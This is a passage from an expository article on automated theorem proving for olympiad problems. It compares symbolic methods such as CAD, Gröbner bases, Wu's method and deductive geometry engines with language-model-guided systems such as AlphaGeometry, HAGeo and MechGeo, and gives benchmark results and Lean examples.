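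Vampire can do some induction by generating induction formulas from suitable goals and adding them to the search. It can handle hundreds of thousands of these formulas. Bártek and colleagues show it immediately proving that the sums of two lists of numbers add up to the sum of the combined list, with the claim itself as the induction hypothesis. Vampire can also generalize a goal before applying induction, for instance by replacing part of an expression with a variable, but an olympiad problem may need a hypothesis that no simple change to the goal would produce.

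Once someone has set up an induction, the remaining arithmetic is often easy for a machine. *SMT-Solving Induction Proofs of Inequalities* (2023) describes a test of several solvers on such problems, with a limit of 20 minutes per problem on an ordinary processor. Z3 timed out on one problem and Yices, another SMT solver, on two. The best method in Mathematica, a commercial algebra system, timed out on four, and cvc5 on 16.

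Invariants, quantities that stay the same throughout a process, are harder still. Chen's invariant for the blackboard game in Problem 1 of 2026 was the greatest common divisor of the prime counts, but the problem mentions neither primes nor counts. A prover that works only with the concepts in the statement would have to build this quantity from logical symbols before it could prove anything about it.

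### Half of Mathlib in ten seconds each

In October 2026, Bodingbauer and Kovács reported how well a modern symbolic prover performs when given good premises. Their tool, Vampire-Hammer, connects Vampire to Lean and turns its proofs into ones that Lean's kernel accepts. With ten seconds for each theorem, it proved 96,289 of 196,083 theorems from Mathlib, or 49%. The test also included several tools that run inside Lean, among them `grind`, a tactic modelled on SMT solvers. Vampire-Hammer proved 21,158 theorems that none of the other tools proved, and all the tools together proved 64%.

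That is a strong result for so little compute, but it does not put half of all olympiad problems within reach of a desktop computer, mainly because Vampire-Hammer received the list of facts that the original proof had used. Selecting those facts from the whole library in advance removes most of the irrelevant steps from the search. Bodingbauer and Kovács state that their test does not measure how well the prover finds premises.

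Mathlib's contributors also tend to build up a theory in small steps, so a theorem often follows mostly from the lemmas just before it, and occasionally the library already contains an equivalent result. An olympiad problem comes without those intermediate lemmas, so a solver has to find them. Ten seconds of search is often too little even when the lemmas are supplied, since no tool could prove 36% of the Mathlib theorems.

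Older results on the miniF2F problems are much lower. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022), a paper on planning formal proofs, reports that Sledgehammer alone solved 10.4% of the test half of the set, and 20.9% when it could also try a list of standard Isabelle tactics. Many miniF2F problems are far easier than anything at the IMO, so the score on olympiad problems alone was probably lower. The provers have since improved, but these figures fit Avigad's remark in *Automated Reasoning for Mathematics* that automated reasoning had so far made almost no impact on mathematics. He expected this to change, partly because of Lean.

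### Decision procedures for real algebra

A computer can solve problems in one large part of school mathematics by following fixed rules. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, equality, order, the words "and", "or" and "not", and the phrases "for all" and "there exists". His book on this method appeared in 1951.

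The algorithm works by quantifier elimination, which replaces a statement about all or some values of a variable with an equivalent one that doesn't mention the variable. For example, Iwane, Matsuzaki and colleagues (2015), in *ロボットは東大に入れるか 2014* ("Can a robot get into the University of Tokyo?"), show that "there is a real number *x* with *x*² + *bx* + *c* = 0" becomes *b*² − 4*c* ≥ 0. Once all the variables under "for all" and "there exists" are gone, only a calculation remains.

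In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Number theory can therefore have no general method like Tarski's, though individual equations can still be easy to solve.

The usual way to eliminate quantifiers in practice is cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD). It divides space into finitely many regions on which no relevant polynomial changes sign, then tests one point in each. For example, CAD can prove that *x*³ + 4 ≥ 3*x*² for every *x* ≥ 0. The difference *x*³ − 3*x*² + 4 is zero only at −1 and 2, so for *x* ≥ 0 its sign can change only at 2. Testing *x* = 1, 2 and 3 gives 2, 0 and 4. None of these is negative, so the three tests prove the claim for every *x* ≥ 0.

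With two variables, the boundaries are curves in the plane. CAD finds where the curves cross or turn back, which reduces the problem to one variable. It solves that problem, then uses the solution to build the regions of the plane. With more variables it repeats this step, eliminating one variable at a time. Each elimination can roughly square the number of polynomials, so ten polynomials could become a hundred after one elimination and 10¹⁶ after four. The computation required is doubly exponential in the number of variables, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

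Olympiad inequalities may have only three or four variables, but Li and colleagues point out that solvers have to introduce more to get rid of fractions and roots. An expression such as √*x* + √*y* needs two new non-negative variables whose squares are *x* and *y*.

### Equations and squares

If a problem contains only equations, a program can use a Gröbner basis, which is a complete set of rewriting rules for polynomials. For example, to prove that *y*³ = 1 given *x*² = *y* and *xy* = 1, the program starts with two rules that replace *x*² with *y* and *xy* with 1. Neither applies to *y*³, so the program needs another rule. It finds one by simplifying *x*²*y* in two ways. The first rule gives *y*², and the second gives *x*. These results must be equal, so the new rule replaces *y*² with *x*. This turns *y*³ into *xy*, which the second rule replaces with 1.

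Buchberger's algorithm produces such rules systematically until no conflicts remain. After that, any polynomial that the given equations force to be zero in this purely algebraic way reduces to zero without any guessing. The method ignores the ordering of the real numbers, so it cannot show, for instance, that *x*² + *y*² = 0 forces both real numbers to be zero. It can also become extremely slow, because the intermediate rules may be far longer than the original ones. Wu's method, a related method that works well for geometry, also turns a proof into polynomial calculations.

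For inequalities, the most convenient proof is often a sum of squares, since the square of a real number is never negative. Nesbitt's inequality, a standard exercise in olympiad training, states that for positive *a*, *b* and *c*

*a*/(*b* + *c*) + *b*/(*c* + *a*) + *c*/(*a* + *b*) ≥ 3/2.

Subtract ½ from each fraction on the left. The first one becomes

*a*/(*b* + *c*) − ½ = [(*a* − *b*) + (*a* − *c*)] / 2(*b* + *c*),

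and the other two have the same shape. The difference *a* − *b* now appears in the first fraction with a plus sign and in the second with a minus sign. Together these two parts are

(*a* − *b*)/2(*b* + *c*) − (*a* − *b*)/2(*a* + *c*) = (*a* − *b*)² / 2(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *c*).

The other differences pair up in the same way. The left side minus 3/2 is therefore a sum of three squares, each divided by a positive quantity, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only when *a* = *b* = *c*.

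A program can search for the squares. Li and colleagues give the example

2*x*² + 2*xy* − 3*x* + *y*² + 9/4 = (*x* + *y*)² + (*x* − 3/2)².

To find the right side, the program chooses which terms may occur inside the squares, here 1, *x* and *y*, and leaves their coefficients unknown. Comparing the two sides then gives a problem in semidefinite programming, a kind of optimization with efficient numerical methods. These methods give approximate numbers, which the program has to turn into exact fractions. The answer is easy to check by multiplying out the brackets.

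That makes sums of squares a good match for Lean. For the inequality *ab* + *bc* + *ca* ≤ *a*² + *b*² + *c*², it is enough to name three squares:

```lean
example (a b c : ℝ) : a*b + b*c + c*a ≤ a^2 + b^2 + c^2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b), sq_nonneg (b - c), sq_nonneg (c - a)]
```

The tactic `nlinarith` tries to combine the given facts into the goal. As in the proof about even numbers, a short piece of the code contains the idea, and a fixed procedure completes the proof. Some true inequalities have no such proof. For example, the polynomial *x*⁴*y*² + *x*²*y*⁴ + 1 − 3*x*²*y*² is never negative, but it is not a sum of squares of polynomials. Multiplying it by *x*² + *y*² + 1 makes it one, but a program has to find that factor, and a larger factor makes the problem larger.

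### Tests on exam and olympiad algebra

A Japanese project tried to turn quantifier elimination into a general solver for school mathematics, with the larger goal of passing the University of Tokyo entrance exam by 2021. *The Most Uncreative Examinee*, by Matsuzaki, Iwane and colleagues, describes a prototype that combines analysis of the problem's wording with computer algebra, using logic as the common language. The method replaces ideas with calculation wherever it can.

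Iwane and colleagues entered a later version in a commercial mock exam. The program could not handle problems about whole numbers or exponential functions. On the paper modelled on the University of Tokyo's exam, it expressed three problems from the humanities version and five from the science version in real algebra, but the calculations needed so much computation that its score hardly rose. Translation was part of the trouble, because a formula that a machine derives from ordinary language usually has more variables and redundant conditions than one a person would write, and each extra variable adds a lot of computation in CAD. The team made some progress by splitting formulas into parts and simplifying the easy parts first.

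In 2018 Matsuzaki, Iwane and colleagues published a library of problems from exercise books, entrance exams and the IMO, and tested their own solver on it. The library covers number theory and combinatorics as well as algebra, geometry and calculus. They wrote the formal statements in a form that a translation program could produce, so solvers must also handle clumsy formulas. This makes the library a harder and more realistic test than one in which an expert has already chosen the best formulation.

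Inequalities allow a more direct comparison between rules and learning, because several teams have used the same 20 olympiad problems. Wei, Sun and Wang collected them from the IMO, its shortlists and national contests for *Proving Olympiad Algebraic Inequalities without Human Demonstrations* (2024). Their prover, AIPS, applies six well-known inequalities and dozens of algebraic transformations. They tested different ways of choosing the next step, allowing 90 minutes per problem on one processor core. Li and colleagues later gave the same problems to general solvers and to their own system, LIPS, with the same time limit.

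| Method | Trained model | Solved, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| AIPS rules, trying everything in order | None | 4 |
| AIPS rules, simplest expressions first | None | 7 |
| Full AIPS | Network that ranks the next steps | 10 |
| Mathematica | None | 12 |
| Group of solvers based on CAD | None | 12 |
| LIPS | GPT-4o, which suggests and ranks steps | 16 |

AIPS solved three more problems with a simple handwritten preference for less deeply nested expressions than with blind search, and the trained network added another three. Yet solvers with no learning did better than the full AIPS. Wei and colleagues had left out brute-force algebra because they wanted proofs that people could read. The solvers in Li and colleagues' test gave only a verdict, with neither a readable proof nor one that Lean could check, and would earn no marks at a contest.

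LIPS divides the work between symbolic programs and GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The symbolic programs list the ways to apply known inequalities and use CAD to remove those that lead to a false statement, which is usually quick because one counterexample is enough. GPT-4o proposes ways to rewrite the expression, since there are infinitely many and no program can list them all. On a larger set of 161 inequalities, LIPS proved 76.3%, compared with 59.0% for the CAD solvers and 57.1% for Mathematica, and Lean checked its proofs. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so the gap is better evidence of the benefit of dividing the work than of the best result available today.

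Functional equations need both kinds of symbolic method. Brown and colleagues first assume that the unknown function has the form *ax*² + *bx* + *c*, substitute this into the equation and solve for the coefficients. For *f*(*x* + *y*) = *xf*(*y*) + *yf*(*x*), all three coefficients are zero, so the only solution of this form is *f*(*x*) = 0. The harder step is to prove that no function of any other form works, and for this the program uses Vampire, Z3 and cvc5.

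Besides inserting simple values, the program generates small conjectures and tries to prove them. A problem from an Indian contest asks for all functions with *f*(*xy* + *f*(*x*)) = *xf*(*y*) + *f*(*x*). The solutions are *f*(*x*) = 0 and *f*(*x*) = *x*, and the hard part is excluding a function that equals 0 at some points and *x* at others. The program assumed there were numbers *c*₁ and *c*₂ with *f*(*c*₁) ≠ *c*₁ and *f*(*c*₂) ≠ 0. It proved that *f*(0) = 0, then that *f*(*c*₁) = 0 and *f*(*c*₂) = *c*₂. With these lemmas, all but one of the solver configurations finished immediately.

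Brown and colleagues tested the program on 79 problems from a teaching collection and 343 from contests around the world, with an hour of processor time for each problem. It solved 21 of the teaching problems and 76 of the contest problems. Without the added techniques, the same solvers solved 13 and 33. So the right substitutions and lemmas more than doubled the number of contest problems solved, but more than three quarters remained unsolved.

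### Within reach and out of reach

Programs that use rules alone work best on problems with a small, fixed number of real variables. For an inequality between three or four positive numbers, the test on 20 olympiad problems suggests that a desktop computer has somewhat better than even odds of finding a proof within 90 minutes, the average time a contestant has per problem. Small systems of polynomial equations are also suitable. Functional equations are worth trying when the answer is a simple polynomial and the proof uses simple substitutions. The answer to Problem 5 of the 2026 IMO, *f*(*x*) = *x* + *c*, has the right form for the search with *ax*² + *bx* + *c*, but the program could still fail to prove that there are no other solutions.

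A small change to a problem can mean that a decision procedure no longer applies. CAD can handle an inequality for three numbers but not the same inequality for *n* numbers, because the number of variables is no longer fixed and the proof needs induction or some other general argument. Tarski's guarantee also no longer holds if the variables are whole numbers instead of real numbers.

Most combinatorics and number theory lies outside these methods. Problems 1, 4 and 6 of 2026 concern every possible sequence of moves, every strategy and every starting number. A general prover can accept such statements and may, in principle, eventually prove them, but its rules don't help it find the invariant or construction that would make the proof short.

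## Geometry, where search without a neural network reaches gold-medal level

Geometry is the only olympiad subject where a program using rules alone can match the best contestants. Of the 150 IMO problems set from 2000 to 2024, 45 were geometry. On a standard test of 30 such problems, an average gold medallist would solve about 26. The program HAGeo solved 28 with ordinary processors and no trained model, as Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*.

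Olympiad geometry needs very few concepts. Google's AlphaGeometry began with nine kinds of statement. For example, two segments can have the same length, two lines can be parallel, and four points can lie on a circle. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that these nine are enough to express 66% of the geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. A diagram with a fixed number of points allows only a limited number of such statements, so a program can derive everything that follows from its rules and then stop, whereas Vampire's search for facts about divisibility can continue indefinitely.

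A program can also test a geometric claim before trying to prove it, by choosing coordinates that meet the problem's conditions and checking whether the claim holds for them. One accurate random diagram is nearly conclusive, because an equation that is false in general almost never holds by chance. The diagram can be hard to draw, however. If a triangle's incentre must be twice as far from *A* as from *B*, for instance, there is no obvious order in which to place the points. Chervonyi and colleagues start from rough positions and shift all the points until every condition holds. They obtained diagrams for 43 of 44 IMO problems within an hour.

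### Coordinates and polynomials

In 1978, Wu Wen-Tsün published a method that turns a geometric proof into algebra. It writes the conditions and the claim as polynomial equations, and arranges the conditions so that each introduces one new unknown. Then it divides the claim's polynomial by those of the conditions in turn. If the final remainder is zero, the claim follows.

Take the theorem that the diagonals of a parallelogram cut each other in half. Place the corners at (0, 0), (*u*, 0), (*u* + *v*, *w*) and (*v*, *w*), and let the diagonals cross at (*x*, *y*). Since this point lies on both diagonals,

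*wx* − (*u* + *v*)*y* = 0 and *w*(*x* − *u*) − (*v* − *u*)*y* = 0.

Subtracting one from the other eliminates *x* and leaves 2*uy* − *uw* = 0, whose only unknown is *y*. The first equation above then introduces *x*.

The claim is that *x* is halfway along, or 2*x* − *u* − *v* = 0. Multiplying its left side by *w* and subtracting 2[*wx* − (*u* + *v*)*y*] removes *x* and leaves (*u* + *v*)(2*y* − *w*). Multiplying that by *u* and subtracting (*u* + *v*)(2*uy* − *uw*) leaves 0. The whole calculation amounts to one identity:

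*uw*(2*x* − *u* − *v*) = 2*u*[*wx* − (*u* + *v*)*y*] + (*u* + *v*)[2*uy* − *uw*].

Both square brackets are zero, so the left side is zero. Therefore 2*x* = *u* + *v*, unless *u* or *w* is 0. The equation for *y* gives the matching result for the height. If *u* = 0, two corners coincide, and if *w* = 0, the parallelogram is flat. The method produces these exceptions automatically, although the usual statement of the theorem leaves them out.

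Wu's method can handle any problem whose conditions and conclusion are all equations, including problems in three dimensions, but in practice the polynomials may become too large. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, tested it on the standard test, IMO-30. Its problems date from 2000 to 2022, and AlphaGeometry's original language can express all of them. Wu's method had solved 10 of them in earlier tests, but Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it on a laptop. Fourteen took less than five seconds each and one took three minutes. Their software could not express four of the problems, and the laptop ran out of memory within five minutes on the other unsolved problems.

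### Deduction until nothing new follows

The other classical approach, the deductive database, stays closer to how people write geometry proofs. It starts with the facts in the problem, applies a fixed list of rules to them, adds the conclusions, and repeats until no rule produces anything new. One important rule is that if the segment *RS* subtends the same angle at *P* and *Q*, then *P*, *Q*, *R* and *S* lie on a circle. The converse is also a rule.

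Many steps in geometry consist of adding and subtracting angles, and linear algebra does this better than a list of rules. The program gives each line a direction, which is its angle to the horizontal, ignoring multiples of 180°. Parallel lines have equal directions, perpendicular lines have directions 90° apart, and two equal angles give a linear equation between four directions. Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve linear equations, then finds what else follows from these equations. For example, if lines *a* and *b* are both perpendicular to *c*, each has the direction of *c* plus 90°, so they are parallel. Taking logarithms makes equations between ratios linear too, since *AB*/*CD* = *EF*/*GH* becomes log *AB* − log *CD* = log *EF* − log *GH*.

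The combination is called DDAR, for deductive database and algebraic reasoning. The two parts take turns, each using the other's results. Li, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested each part's contribution in *Euclid-Omni*. Their engine solved 16 of the IMO-30 problems, but none when they removed either the algebra or the rules.

DDAR ignores multiples of 180°, so it can't distinguish an angle of 60° from one of 120°. This often simplifies olympiad proofs but is unsuitable for calculating an angle, so the Euclid-Omni engine uses ordinary angles. DDAR also relies on its diagram for conditions such as "these three points are not on a line", so a proof may cover only diagrams arranged like the one the program drew.

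Speed matters because a solver may have to run the engine thousands of times on one problem. AlphaGeometry's engine looked for similar triangles by comparing combinations of points. AlphaGeometry2's engine gives each triangle a label that depends only on its shape and looks for labels that occur twice. This method and a faster implementation cut the average run time on 25 hard problems from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4.

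### Points that are not in the problem

DDAR can stop without finding a proof even when the theorem is true. Let *H* be the point where the altitudes from *B* and *C* in triangle *ABC* meet. To prove that the third altitude also passes through *H*, it is enough to show that *AH* is perpendicular to *BC*. The database starts with *BH* ⊥ *AC* and *CH* ⊥ *AB*. With only these four points, DDAR can deduce almost nothing new, and it soon stops.

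Now add the point *E* where *BH* meets *AC* and the point *F* where *CH* meets *AB*. Write d(*AB*) for the direction of the line *AB*.

- The angles *BEC* and *BFC* are both right angles, so *B*, *C*, *E* and *F* lie on a circle. This gives d(*AC*) − d(*EF*) = d(*BC*) − d(*AB*).
- The angles *AEH* and *AFH* are right angles too, so *A*, *E*, *F* and *H* lie on a circle. This gives d(*AB*) − d(*AH*) = d(*EF*) − d(*BH*).
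- Eliminating d(*EF*) gives d(*AH*) = d(*BC*) + d(*BH*) − d(*AC*). Since *BH* ⊥ *AC*, the last two terms differ by 90°, so *AH* ⊥ *BC*.

*E* and *F* are auxiliary constructions, like the two midpoints in Chen's proof of Problem 2 of 2026. The proof is routine once they are in the diagram, so the difficulty is choosing them. Ten points can determine 45 lines with hundreds of crossings, and circles and midpoints add more candidates. With 1,000 candidates at each stage, there are a billion ways to add three points.

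Sometimes the useful extra point coincides with one already in the diagram. Suppose lines *a* and *b* cross at *X*, and the task is to prove that *X* lies on a certain circle. It may be easier to start with a point *X*′ where *a* meets the circle and prove that *X*′ lies on *b*, which makes *X* and *X*′ the same point. AlphaGeometry's first engine could not use this trick because it required points with different names to be in different places.

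*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and He, January 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, which uses a language model to choose which points to add. There were too few human proofs in a suitable language to train on, so the team generated its own. Their program drew random diagrams, ran the engine to deduce everything it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. Some proofs used points that weren't needed to state the conclusion. In the diagram above, for example, *AH* ⊥ *BC* would be such a conclusion, with *E* and *F* as the extra points. The team trained the model on 100 million synthetic problems, which taught it to suggest the missing points.

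AlphaGeometry first runs the engine on a problem. If this fails, the language model adds a point and the engine tries again, with many such attempts running in parallel. AlphaGeometry's published score on IMO-30 was 25, and the engine alone scored 14. Sinha and colleagues found that Wu's method solved two of the five problems AlphaGeometry had missed, for a combined score of 27. Wu's method and DDAR together, with no language model, solved 21.

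### Looking for coincidences

HAGeo has no language model to suggest points. Instead, it calculates where possible new points would be and looks for coincidences. Any two lines that are not parallel cross somewhere, but if a third line passes through the same point, there is probably a reason, and that reason may help with the proof. HAGeo's candidates include:

- a point where three or more lines, or a mixture of lines and circles, meet
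- a midpoint that also lies on another line or circle
- the reflection of one point in another, if it lies on another line or circle
- the foot of a perpendicular, if it also lies on another line
- some random constructions, for variety

The program picks a candidate at random, adds it to the diagram and repeats this for up to six rounds. Then it runs DDAR again for up to 60 seconds. It makes up to 4,096 such attempts. For Problem 6 of 2008, one of the harder problems in the set, the successful attempt added only the feet of two perpendiculars.

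Duan and colleagues ran the IMO-30 test on a machine with 64 processor cores and a limit of 1.5 hours. DDAR alone solved 15 problems. It solved 25 with extra points chosen at random, and 28 with the search for coincidences. An IMO gold medallist checked the proofs by hand.

They credit AlphaGeometry with 24 solutions instead of 25 because one of its published proofs is wrong. In the proof for Problem 1 of 2020, the ninth step relates two angles in a way that requires the points *M*, *N* and *E* to lie on a line, which no earlier step establishes. A symbolic engine's proofs are therefore not automatically trustworthy. Its rules are ordinary computer code, and no separate kernel checks the results, as Lean's kernel does for proofs produced by tactics. The combined score with Wu's method also falls from 27 to 26, unless Wu's method can solve that problem.

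The random result suggests that AlphaGeometry's language model matters less than it first seemed, but the two systems differ in more than their choice of points. HAGeo's engine, which the random version also uses, averages 1.75 seconds per problem, compared with 42.77 for AlphaGeometry's on the same machine, and it allows two names for the same point. Comparing random points with coincidences better isolates the effect of the choice of points, since both use the same engine.

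IMO-30 is also a fairly easy test. Duan and colleagues collected 409 olympiad problems that users of a Chinese mathematics app had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.47, compared with 2.85 for IMO-30. The table shows how many problems each method solved, with the number of attempts in brackets.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points (2,048) | HAGeo (2,048) | HAGeo (8,192) |
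|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 149 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 93 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 36 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 287 |

Every method solves a much smaller share of the harder problems. HAGeo solved 93% of the easiest group but only 9 of the 65 problems rated 5 or higher, even with 8,192 attempts. Making four times as many attempts added just three problems in those two groups. AlphaGeometry had to use a smaller search than in its original tests to fit the time limit, so its column probably understates what it can do with more hardware.

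HAGeo also solved the geometry problems from the 2024 and 2025 IMOs within 20 seconds each. Their difficulty ratings were 2.5 and 3.2, so both were in the range where it usually succeeds.

### What a trained model adds

Two systems with language models, AlphaGeometry2 and TongGeometry, have solved all 30 problems in IMO-30. AlphaGeometry2 runs several searches at once, some deep and narrow and others shallow and wide, which share any facts they prove about the original diagram. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes TongGeometry, which uses one model to suggest constructions and another to estimate how many steps remain. The IMO-30 scores of these two systems and the others are as follows.

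| System | How it chooses extra points | Engine alone | Full system | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's method with DDAR | Adds none | 21 | 21 | Laptop, 5 minutes per problem |
| Euclid-Omni | One language model | 16 | 22 | 90 minutes per problem |
| AlphaGeometry | One language model | 14 | 24 | 246 cores and 4 GPUs, under 90 minutes |
| DDAR with random points | Chance | 15 | 25 | 64 cores, 1.5 hours |
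| HAGeo | Coincidences | 15 | 28 | 64 cores, 1.5 hours |
| TongGeometry | Two language models | 18 | 30 | 32 cores and 1 GPU, up to 38 minutes |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Several language models | 15 | 30 | Google's own AI chips |

TongGeometry can run on a single powerful workstation, but preparing it involved generating billions of theorems on 10,368 processor cores over 30 days. Euclid-Omni's model was trained on only 100,000 synthetic problems, and the system solved fewer problems than DDAR with random points. The general language models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each raised the Euclid-Omni engine's score by just one problem. A language model is evidently not always a good source of constructions, and a fast engine with many attempts can solve more problems.

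On IMO-30 the best neural systems solve only two more problems than HAGeo, but larger tests suggest that good models add more. TongGeometry solved 183 of 225 olympiad problems, compared with 101 using its rules alone. Without the model that estimates the remaining steps, it solved only six fewer, so most of the benefit came from the suggested constructions. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of the 50 problems that its team derived from all 45 IMO geometry problems of 2000 to 2024, and its engine alone solved 16. It also solved 20 of 30 problems chosen from among the hardest that the IMO had shortlisted but never used. That is a much higher rate than HAGeo's on its hardest groups of problems, although the problems are different.

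Without a search, the single most likely suggestions from AlphaGeometry2's model solved only 2 of the 26 problems for which the full system needed to add points to the diagram. Taking 32 varied suggestions raised this to 9. The other 17 needed the larger search.

The two approaches can perform similarly on a moderately difficult problem, such as Problem 4 of the 2024 olympiad. AlphaGeometry2 solved it within 30 seconds by adding one point, *E*, on the line from *B* to the incentre, such that *AEB* is a right angle. This creates pairs of similar triangles that connect two angles with no obvious relationship. Myers gave the proof full marks. HAGeo later solved the problem in under 20 seconds without a neural network.

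On harder problems, a language model can also help by proposing intermediate claims. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes InternGeometry, in which a model reasons in prose and then either adds a point or gives the engine a smaller result to prove. It solved 44 of the 50 problems, but only 35 when it could add points but not propose claims. It solved Problem 6 of 2018 and Problem 6 of 2023, which AlphaGeometry2 had failed to solve. Chervonyi and colleagues attribute those failures to missing techniques such as inversion, a transformation that can turn circles into lines. InternGeometry found an ordinary proof of the 2018 problem by chasing angles, where most human solvers had used inversion, trigonometry or complex numbers. It used a lot of computation, with up to 256 attempts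 per problem and up to 200 steps per attempt.

### Problems outside the language

A small language makes the search manageable but cannot express some problems. AlphaGeometry2 added statements about moving points and about sums of angles or lengths, which raised its coverage of IMO geometry from 66% to 88%. The remaining problems involve three dimensions, inequalities, more complicated equations, or an unspecified number of points. Problem 1 of 2006 is to prove that one distance is at least as large as another. Problem 6 of 2020 is to prove that, for any *n* points at least 1 apart, there is a line that separates them without passing too close to any. A language in which every point has its own name cannot state this for all *n*.

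Lean can express such problems, but less conveniently than a small language can. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) brings the old polynomial methods into Lean. A language model plans the proof and selects which parts to turn into algebra. An ordinary algebra program then searches for an identity like the one for the parallelogram, and Lean's kernel checks both the identity and the rest of the proof.

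Problem 1 of 2008 shows why the planning helps. Three circles pass through the point *H* where the altitudes of a triangle meet, and their centres are the midpoints of the sides. Each circle cuts its own side at two points, and the task is to prove that all six points lie on one circle. Written out directly, this takes 22 unknown coordinates and 16 quadratic equations. MechGeo instead worked with *O*, the centre of the circle through the triangle's corners. Let *M* be the midpoint of *BC* and *A*₁ one of the points on *BC*. Since *OM* is perpendicular to *BC*, Pythagoras gives

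*OA*₁² = *OM*² + *MA*₁² = *OM*² + *MH*².

The same method works for the other five points. It remains to show that the sum on the right is the same for all three sides. Each of these smaller calculations needs at most ten coordinates.

The algebra also contributes a lot. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as its language model and two hours per problem, MechGeo proved 73 of 231 formal statements. It proved 29 without the external algebra program and 19 without the tools for turning geometry into polynomials.

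With the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, the prover settled all 43 past IMO problems in the test. It proved 29 of the machine-written Lean statements as written and found counterexamples to the other 14, usually because the translation had left out a condition that is obvious from the diagram. One statement allowed a parallelogram to be flat, the same exception that Wu's method finds in the theorem about diagonals. After experts corrected the 14 statements, MechGeo proved those too. Even experts can miss such omissions. In a larger test of 200 translations, they judged 157 to be faithful, but the prover refuted 22 of those.

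MechGeo also translated and proved Problem 2 of 2026 without human corrections. The Lean file has 569 lines and took the prover about 82 minutes, slightly less than a contestant's average time per problem.

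## Search guided by a language model, one formal step at a time

A geometry engine can list every fact that its rules yield from a diagram, so the only suggestions it needs are extra points to add. A prover working in Lean has far more options, because each step can apply any fact in Mathlib or introduce an entirely new expression. In search guided by a language model, a model trained on earlier proofs suggests these steps. AlphaProof solved three problems of the 2024 IMO this way.

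*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) illustrates why a language model helps with a proof of 3 + 2 = 5 in Metamath, a proof assistant with almost no automation. The first step uses the rule that if *A* = *B* and *B* = *C*, then *A* = *C*. The goal supplies *A* and *C*, but the prover has to choose *B*. A useful choice is 4 + 1, because Metamath defines 5 as 4 + 1. Fixed rules can't easily find this expression, but a language model can write it as a likely continuation of the text. Choosing witnesses and induction hypotheses is the same problem on a larger scale.

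### One goal, step by step

The search treats the proof state as text. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, use the example that if *n* ≤ *m*, then *n* + *k* ≤ *m* + *k*. The model receives something like this:

```lean
n m k : ℕ
h : n ≤ m
⊢ n + k ≤ m + k
```

The last line is the goal, and the lines above it list what the prover may use. The model, trained on pairs of states and tactics from human proofs, writes several possible tactics for this state. A search program runs each one in Lean, which returns an error or a new state. A short search might go as follows.

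| Goal | Tactic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *n* + *k* ≤ *m* + *k* | `exact h` | Error, because `h` is a different statement |
| *n* + *k* ≤ *m* + *k* | `apply Nat.le_of_lt` | New goal: *n* + *k* < *m* + *k* |
| *n* + *k* ≤ *m* + *k* | `induction k` | Two new goals: the case 0, and the step from *k* to *k* + 1 |
| *n* + 0 ≤ *m* + 0 | `exact h` | Proved |
| *n* + (*k* + 1) ≤ *m* + (*k* + 1) | `apply Nat.succ_le_succ` | New goal: *n* + *k* ≤ *m* + *k* |
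| *n* + *k* ≤ *m* + *k* | `assumption` | Proved, because induction supplies this fact |

The error in the first row does almost no harm. The step in the second row is more harmful. Lean accepts it because proving that one number is smaller than another also proves that it is at most the other. But the new goal is false when *n* = *m*, and Lean doesn't warn of this, so all further work on that goal is wasted. Lample and colleagues point out that a weak move in chess need not lose the game, whereas a theorem prover often turns a provable goal into one that has no proof.

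Running the tactics can take longer than generating them. *Keep the Proof State Live* (2026) describes systems that rebuild the proof state for every branch of the search. Loading Mathlib takes about 60 seconds each time, and rechecking the theorem up to the current goal takes an estimated further 18 to 735 seconds. On a single machine, these two steps account for over 99% of the time per branch. A prover can avoid most of this delay by saving each state and starting new branches from the saved copy.

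### Choosing the next state

After a few steps the search tree has many unfinished states, and the search program has to choose which to expand next. To expand a state, the program samples tactics for it, runs them and adds the results to the tree.

GPT-f, the prover that Polu and Sutskever built at OpenAI, uses best-first search. It scores each goal by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigned to the tactics leading there, and expands the goal with the highest score. Suppose the model gives `induction k` a probability of 0.3 and `apply Nat.le_of_lt` a probability of 0.2. The search expands the two induction goals first. If the best tactic for one of them has a probability of 0.5, the resulting goal scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is below 0.2, so the search turns to the false goal produced by `apply Nat.le_of_lt`. Because scores fall with every step, the search tends to try many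 short sequences of tactics before it extends any of them far.

The probability of a tactic is also a poor guide to whether the resulting goal has a proof. Many provers therefore train a value estimate, which predicts how promising a state is. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that sorts goals into eleven classes, one for goals with no known proof and ten for different proof lengths. A weighted average turns the model's prediction into a number between 0 and 1, with 1 for the shortest proofs. Best-first search can use this number as its score.

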